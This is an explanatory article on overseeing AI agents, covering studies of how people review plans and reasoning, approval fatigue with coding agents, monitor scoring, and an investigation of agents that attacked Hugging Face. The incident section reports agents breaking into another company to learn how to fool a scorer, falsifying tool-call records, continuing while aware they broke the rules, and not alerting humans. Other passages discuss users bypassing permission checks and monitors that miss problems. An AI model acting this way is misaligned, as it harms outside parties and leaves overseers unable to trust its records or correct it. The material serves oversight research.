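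Some of that trust was reasonable. The credit-card plan scored only 3, but the assistant usually completed the task, so people who expected a correct result were usually right. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task, where at least 80% of participants trusted the plan. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The assistant turned each main step into a single action, so it missed one of the transactions.

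They had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but the plan looks fine to anyone who isn't thinking of it. To catch this kind of mistake, a reviewer needs to know both what the text means in English and how the executor will interpret it.

Letting people edit the plans helped little. The currency plan needed a step split in two, and the editing screen had a button for this, but success on that task rose only from zero to between 10% and 13%. Participants also made correct plans worse. Success on the alarm task was 89% to 95% when people had to accept the plan and 75% to 82% when they could edit it. People who could edit also found the work more demanding and frustrating, and their trust did not match the quality of the plans any better.

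Checking the actions was more useful in the trip task. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, success rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct the assistant's choices as it made them.

However, participants who realised during execution that the currency plan was missing a step could not go back and add it. They could only approve or correct the actions already in the plan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, as happened here.

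The participants also had little to lose. The tasks involved no real money, and participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. People might read more carefully when an agent is spending their own savings. But current models write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, and the remaining flaws may be harder to see.

### Whether reading the reasoning helps

The reasoning behind an answer can help a reader find mistakes, but this depends heavily on its layout. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and fact-finding problems. Fifty people, mostly recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors in solutions presented in six formats. Four are shown here.

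| Format | Located the planted error | Flagged an error in a correct solution | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Participants found nearly every error in plain step-by-step reasoning. The plan-first format most resembles the text of a hierarchical agent. Participants did no better with it than with a direct answer, yet it was the most common favourite. A developer who picks a format by asking users what they like could easily pick one that makes errors harder to find.

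The evidence is limited, though. Each participant judged each format only once in this test, so each row in the table is based on at most 50 judgments, some of altered solutions and some of correct ones. The formats also differed in length and wording.

Participants also named the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation. Lim and colleagues contrast this opinion with the format's false-alarm rate, which was the highest of the six. But participants found 90.5% of the planted errors in that format, so their opinion wasn't unreasonable.

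A missing step is harder to spot than a wrong one. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 paid online workers a picture with a short scenario, a moral verdict and the reasoning behind it, then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| What the researchers had done to the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5% |
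| Removed an important step | 39.4% |
| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |
| Added an invented detail | 66.3% |

Removing a step raised the share of readers who reported an error by only about 24 percentage points, since 15.5% reported one where there was none. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning of six vision-language models.

Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. They had no clear effect on how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the model.

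Readers who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge the reasoning by whether they accept the conclusion, but spotting an error could also lead readers to reject the verdict. Moral questions are also a deliberately hard case because they have no agreed answer to look up, whereas an engineer reviewing a plan can run the tests.

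Omissions are particularly hard for plan reviewers to notice. The orchestrator's original instruction didn't forbid changing the tests, and its rationale for library B didn't mention the engineer's comment. An overseer can find a contradiction by reading the plan carefully, but she can notice an omission only if she already knows the missing fact.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of how people diagnose errors in reasoning traces, participants lost track of long, repetitive text and struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the model had corrected itself along the way. Some started with the model's initial plan, others went to its key assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. They checked steps by searching the web or relying on what they already knew. Two overseers who look in different places could therefore miss different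 errors in the same trace.

### What users of coding agents approve

Under its original default settings, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and many stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the approval rate had reached 97%.

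Most of the commands a coding agent runs are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure how often people catch a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. Partway through each coding session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

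Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces these requests. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less at stake than most developers. Low stakes might explain why so few testers caught the command, but they don't readily explain why the rate fell during a session, since the stakes stayed the same.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that many developers read the plans and have opinions about them, which is encouraging for oversight through plans. Developers also know their own projects, unlike the participants who trusted the currency plan. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved. A developer may reject a sound plan because reading it made her realise she wants something else.

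People also change their habits with experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they intervene before or after any damage is done.

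Many users were already avoiding permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and the rule was often broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which an automated check decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as an early version for teams, and in August Anthropic announced that it would become the default on most individual and team plans. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

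### A time budget

Even a perfectly attentive overseer can read only so much. The share of an agent's text that she can review is

$$\text{share} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{T}{n \times r \times t}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of seconds per hour she spends reading, $n$ is the number of agents, $r$ is the number of items each agent produces per hour, and $t$ is the number of seconds she needs per item.

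Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks in when he needs to. Suppose an overseer has four agents and spends 15 minutes of every hour reading. Each agent takes a step every 30 seconds, and she needs 15 seconds to read each step. Each agent also writes two plans an hour, and she needs two minutes to read each plan. Suppose another overseer has 100 workers, each of which gets a new instruction every ten minutes, and each instruction takes 30 seconds to read. All of these numbers are invented except the four agents.

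| What she reads | Reading time needed per hour of work | Share reviewed in 15 minutes | Share reviewed in a full hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of one agent | 30 minutes | 50% | 100% |
| Every step of four agents | 2 hours | 12.5% | 50% |
| Only the plans of four agents | 16 minutes | 94% | 100% |
| Every instruction to 100 workers | 5 hours | 5% | 20% |
| Every step of 100 workers | 50 hours | 0.5% | 2% |

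A reviewer has time to read the plans of a few agents, which is a good practical argument for having agents write them. With 100 workers, she can't keep up even with the instructions. The estimate of 15 seconds is also optimistic, because she can read a command in that time but often can't look up what it would do.

A reviewer will also miss some of the dangerous steps she reads. If she reviews 12.5% of the steps at random and, like the testers, catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones she sees, she stops 1.7% of all the dangerous steps.

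Reading more steps may not help an overseer much if her attention drops. If she read a random third of the steps and caught 17% of the dangerous ones among them, she would stop about 5.7% of all dangerous steps. That is slightly more than if she read every step but caught only 5% of the dangerous ones. This assumes that reading less keeps her alert, which Anthropic's experiment didn't test. She would do much better by reading the riskiest steps, but with 100 workers she would need software to find them.

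### Judging a rationale by what experts can check

With so little time, an overseer has to choose what to check in a rationale. The previous sections discussed whether a rationale reflects the planner's actual computation. The overseer could instead ignore that question and judge the rationale by external criteria, such as whether its claims are true, whether they support the plan, and whether the plan meets the standards that experts in the field would apply to a colleague's work.

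Drexler took this approach in 2023 with role architectures. Lim and colleagues take a similar approach to reasoning traces. They ask whether a trace helps people evaluate an answer and leave aside whether it accurately records how the model reasoned. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In their framework, the overseer compares a system's behaviour with outside benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards and professional norms.

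In the library example, an engineer could check that B supports more date formats. She could also ask whether the company needs those formats, whether anyone still maintains B, and whether A would do the job with fewer changes. She doesn't need the model's weights or reasoning trace for this, and she could ask the same questions about a person's plan. The answers also stay valid if the developer later retrains the orchestrator.

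For review to work, the rationale has to contain claims that someone can check. Mirsky and colleagues argue that people should be able to identify an explanation's assumptions, challenge a premise and see how the conclusion changes. They also argue that interfaces should keep the links to the evidence. They recommend model reconciliation, in which software works out where the person's understanding of a task differs from the agent's and builds the explanation around the difference. This could help with omissions. For example, if the overseer assumes that tests are off limits but the worker's understanding of the task allows changes to them, the explanation should include that difference. But this requires an accurate picture of what the overseer believes, which the software may not have.

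The main objection to external criteria is that they don't reveal the orchestrator's motives. The orchestrator's rationale for library B passes the check even though it omits the comment that determined the choice. If an attacker had planted that comment, nothing in the rationale would make the reviewer suspicious, and she would have to find the malicious code in the library itself. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. An orchestrator could give three sound reasons for choosing B and omit a serious reason against it, and the reviewer would notice only if she already knew of the problem or looked for it.

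A planner with a bad motive could also confine itself to plans that experts would accept. Suppose it often has several good options and consistently picks the one that gives it the widest access to the company's systems. Each plan would pass expert review on its merits. The overseer could look for this pattern by applying an external criterion to many plans, such as by counting how often the planner asked for wide access when narrower access would have been enough. The count wouldn't reveal the planner's motive, but she could restrict its access without knowing the motive.

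## Automated readers and the records of many agents

On the invented figures used earlier, someone who oversees 100 workers and spends a full hour reading could get through about a fifth of their instructions. A monitor, usually another language model, can read all of them without tiring. But the overseer then depends on the monitor's judgement, so she needs to know how good it is.

### A property of the text and its reader

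Monitorability is how well a given reader can detect a given property of the agent from its text and actions, so it depends on the reader and the property as well as the trace. If a worker writes "refresh the saved results so the run is green", an experienced programmer may recognise a plan to edit a test, while a small model may classify it as routine maintenance. A monitor that catches edited tests may still miss a biased choice of library.

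Li and colleagues, who drew up the four tiers of access, also require that a monitor at least beat a simple baseline on cases not used to develop it. The baseline matters because bad behaviour is usually rare. If 95% of workers leave the tests alone, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time.

### Scoring a monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests that other developers now run on their own models. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three types. The examples in the last column are invented.

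| Type of test | What the monitor looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | signs that something the researchers added influenced the model | the engineer's comment led the orchestrator to choose library B |
| Process | evidence of a valid route to a correct answer | the steps that located the fault in the parser |
| Outcome property | a property of the output that researchers have labelled separately | the worker passed the tests by cheating |

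*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes a version in which the monitor reads the trace and some context but not the final answer, so it can't work backwards from the answer.

The intervention test resembles the hint test, but it allows for choices the model would have made anyway. In the earlier library example, the orchestrator chose B in 18 of 20 runs with the engineer's comment and 5 of 20 without it. Suppose a monitor reads the 18 traces and attributes 12 of the choices to the comment. The calculation is

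$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.90 - 0.25}{0.90} \approx 0.72, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{12/18}{R}\right) \approx 0.92$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates of choosing B with and without the comment. $R$ is the smallest share of the 18 choices that the comment could have caused, which is 13/18. The formula counts all 12 of the monitor's detections as being among those 13 choices, which gives a sensitivity of 12/13.

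Fu and colleagues prove that this figure is only an upper bound. Five of the detections might be runs in which the orchestrator would have chosen B anyway. The monitor would then have caught only 7 of the 13 choices that the comment caused, or 54%. Running the test more often may not narrow the range, because nobody can observe what the orchestrator would have chosen in the same run without the comment. The upper and lower bounds are equal only if the orchestrator never chooses B without the comment.

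The full score also takes account of false alarms:

$$\text{score} = \text{sensitivity} \times \sqrt{TNR_1 \times TNR_0}$$

$TNR_1$ is the share of traces the monitor correctly leaves unflagged among runs where the comment was present but the orchestrator didn't choose B. $TNR_0$ is the same share among runs without the comment. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 despite having perfect sensitivity.

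Chance can also inflate the scores. A developer has to pick questions on which the added material changes the model's behaviour, and some will appear to qualify by luck. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling 30 responses per question with the added material and 30 without, and using separate responses to choose the questions and to score the monitor. On the process tests, the Beam model matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size.

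*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that one of the main findings by Guan and colleagues is that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. DiffusionGemma is one exception, since it writes shorter traces than the corresponding Gemma model but scored about the same.

Guan and colleagues also compared monitors that read only the trace, only the actions, or everything. Fu and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which monitors caught cheating on coding tasks better when they could read the trace than when they saw only actions and outputs. The gain depends on the model and the behaviour, though. In OpenAI's decoy-server test of GPT-6 Astra, only the monitor that could see the actions kept catching every successful attack.

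Fu and colleagues then tried to train models to write traces that are easier to monitor. They built pairs of prompts with and without an added influence, and used three training methods that encourage a model to describe what the influence did. All three generally raised scores on twelve kinds of task from another benchmark. But for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the score on one of those tasks rose by 12.45 points using the upper bound and fell by 6.22 using the lower one, so someone who saw only the upper bound would have reported a clear improvement.

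One of the three methods rewards the model according to a judge's reading of its trace. Rewarding disclosure is safer than penalising mentions of cheating, because the model earns no reward for leaving the disclosure out. The model could still learn to write acknowledgements that judges look for, and the tests can't rule this out for influences that nobody planted.

### Two monitors that misled

The two experiments by Li and colleagues show how easy it is to misinterpret a monitor's results. In one, a jury of three OpenAI models judged how well three open-weight models had analysed code for security flaws. The jury had the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the researchers compared these labels with a person's. The table gives the total results for the three models.

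| Person's label | Jury said incorrect | Jury said partially correct | Jury said correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (34) | 4 | 27 | 3 |
| Partially correct (35) | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| Correct (102) | 18 | 26 | 58 |

The jury labelled only 4 of the 34 wrong analyses incorrect and most of the others partially correct. An overseer who rechecked every analysis not labelled "correct" would have rechecked 31 of the 34 wrong analyses and 44 of the 102 correct ones. Of the 25 analyses the jury labelled incorrect, the person had judged 18 correct. The jury's label matched the person's 51% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 60% of the time.

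In one case, a model described a memory error that the code couldn't produce, because the functions it blamed all stop at the same character. The jury unanimously accepted the explanation. Under stricter instructions, which required quotations from the code, the jury made the opposite mistake and accepted almost nothing as correct.

These figures probably overstate how badly the jury would do on ordinary work, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the monitor had got wrong. A jury of models from three companies was better at separating correct analyses from the rest, although one of its members often returned no usable vote. But a second human expert, given the same material as the original jury, agreed with the first expert's labels much more closely than the jury did, so the material was good enough for a better reader.

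The jury's failure does not mean that the traces were unfaithful, because the jury could have compared each analysis with the reference answer whether or not the trace reflected the model's computation. A developer who made the model write longer traces in response would be changing the wrong part of the system.

The other monitor, GPT-5.4, did much better, correctly judging in all 22 cases whether a false hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answer was also right in all 22, because the model gave the hinted wrong answer whenever the hint had changed its answer and the correct answer otherwise. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the trace helped or was faithful.

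The remedy is to compare the monitor with a check that doesn't read the workers' traces. If a script that lists changed test files catches as many edited tests as the monitor does, the overseer can use the script instead. She can then keep the monitor for what the list doesn't show, such as why a worker made an otherwise reasonable change.

Li and colleagues want researchers to state which links in the chain from model to monitor they have tested and which they have assumed. By this standard, the second experiment would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not presenting the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. They also point out that once monitors surpass people, agreement with human labels will no longer be a good test of them. Researchers will need other evidence, such as whether a reported flaw works when someone tries it.

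### Plans that no single log contains

In these tests, a monitor mostly sees one trace at a time, but a hierarchical agent can spread a decision over several traces. Suppose the orchestrator asks a worker why the date tests are failing. The worker replies that the tests compare the parser's output with a file of saved results. The orchestrator then tells a second worker to refresh the saved results and a third to rerun the tests, which now pass.

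Together, the agents have done the same thing as the worker that edited the test. But the first worker answered a question accurately, the second did what looks like maintenance, and the third reported a true result, so a monitor that read each worker's trace separately could reasonably pass all three. The orchestrator's trace might show what the refresh was for, but the orchestrator may have decided on the refresh without writing down its purpose.

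Some information also disappears at each handoff. A message usually contains an instruction or a result, while the reasons and doubts stay in the sender's trace. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs every agent's log and has to know which agent wrote each message, which agents read it, and in what order. If one of the agents belongs to another company, the investigator may never get that agent's log.

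In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that some failures arise between agents and are beyond any one organisation's controls. They add that such failures would be harder to follow if agents' messages gradually became unreadable to people, or if oversight became overloaded before anyone could intervene.

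### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation that followed is the largest public test so far of what people can learn from the text that many agents produce. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

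Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists its main sources as the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning traces. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

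One agent became the planner for this group, though nobody at OpenAI had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents divided its assignments further. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. An overseer who read only one of those nine transcripts would have seen an agent following a request from an unfamiliar agent, but would have missed much of the reasoning behind the request, which was in another agent's log.

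The investigators could connect these pieces because they had both the board and the transcripts. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The messages were in a sort of English, but most were long strings of abbreviations and agents' names joined by underscores. Even in context, the investigators sometimes couldn't tell what a phrase meant.

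### What the text showed about motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the agents had together already worked out how to produce answers that would look right. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly.

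As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents were trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. This would be very hard to infer from their actions, because a break-in looks much the same whether the intruder wants answers or information about a scorer.

The investigators also examined the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

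| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60 of them and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These counts are rough because a model did the classification and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

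The traces also showed that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Many of the agents understood the rules and carried on anyway, so clearer instructions might not prevent a repeat.

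These conclusions all assume that the traces are largely accurate. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had closed off after the incident, and the investigators couldn't query it. They therefore couldn't rerun an agent with one influence changed to see whether its decision changed. The evidence is still fairly strong, because hundreds of agents wrote similar things while working and then acted accordingly, but it can't rule out a shared influence that none of them wrote down.

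Some questions were also outside the agreed scope, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Outsiders see less of the evidence than the investigators did, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty raw extracts from the traces, and the rest are paraphrases.

### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, which showed the agent running one command when it had run another. The agents were testing ways to deceive the scorer. Every falsification the investigators found was small and easy to spot, but they acknowledge that a better one might have left no evidence.

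Earlier sections recommended checking a model's text against its actions, but in these transcripts the record of actions was sometimes false, while the agents openly discussed falsifying it in their traces. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, but they suggest that OpenAI's policy of not training on traces may have left the agents unconcerned about who read them. An overseer needs both the traces and the record of actions, and the latter should come from a system the agents can't access.

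The investigators estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because resets of the agents' working environments had erased it. The investigators found no sign that an agent had edited its transcript, but they couldn't rule it out.

### Who read the transcripts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check. Wijk and colleagues say an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in that time without the agents.

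The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first analysis might have made the submission sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

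GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They could have reduced this risk by giving a sample of transcripts to another company's model, if OpenAI had allowed the data to leave.

The 7% figure is probably too low, because the monitor's search for falsified tool calls missed several cases, including one by the agent that had set up the board. An investigator could estimate the true share by adding transcripts with similar, known falsifications and counting how many the monitor finds. If it found 40 out of 50, the 96 real cases already found would suggest a total of about 120, or 9%. This test would not show how often the monitor misses falsifications unlike the planted ones.

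### Whether a monitor would have raised the alarm

In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It also says that its current trace monitor, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that its automatic review system flagged many dangerous actions when run on some of the transcripts.

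This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. However, OpenAI ran that review on transcripts it already knew to be bad, so the review tested sensitivity but not the rate of false alarms. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting a problem in one transcript is different from raising a useful alert across millions.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 out of 100,000 agents are starting something serious, and that a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,010 alerts, of which 9 or 10 would be real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours. OpenAI could reduce this work by grouping alerts from agents using the same board, but only if its monitor connected their logs.

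An alert also has to lead someone to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using such a board a month earlier. OpenAI therefore had warnings before the attack, and a trace monitor would have helped only if staff had taken its alerts more seriously than those warnings. They might have, since a sentence about attacking another company is harder to dismiss than unusual network traffic.

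OpenAI has since said it is putting significantly more computing power into trace monitoring. It also plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. Under that rule, the June evaluation would have paused only if the alert had stayed unresolved. The on-call staff had already looked at the alert and let the agents continue.
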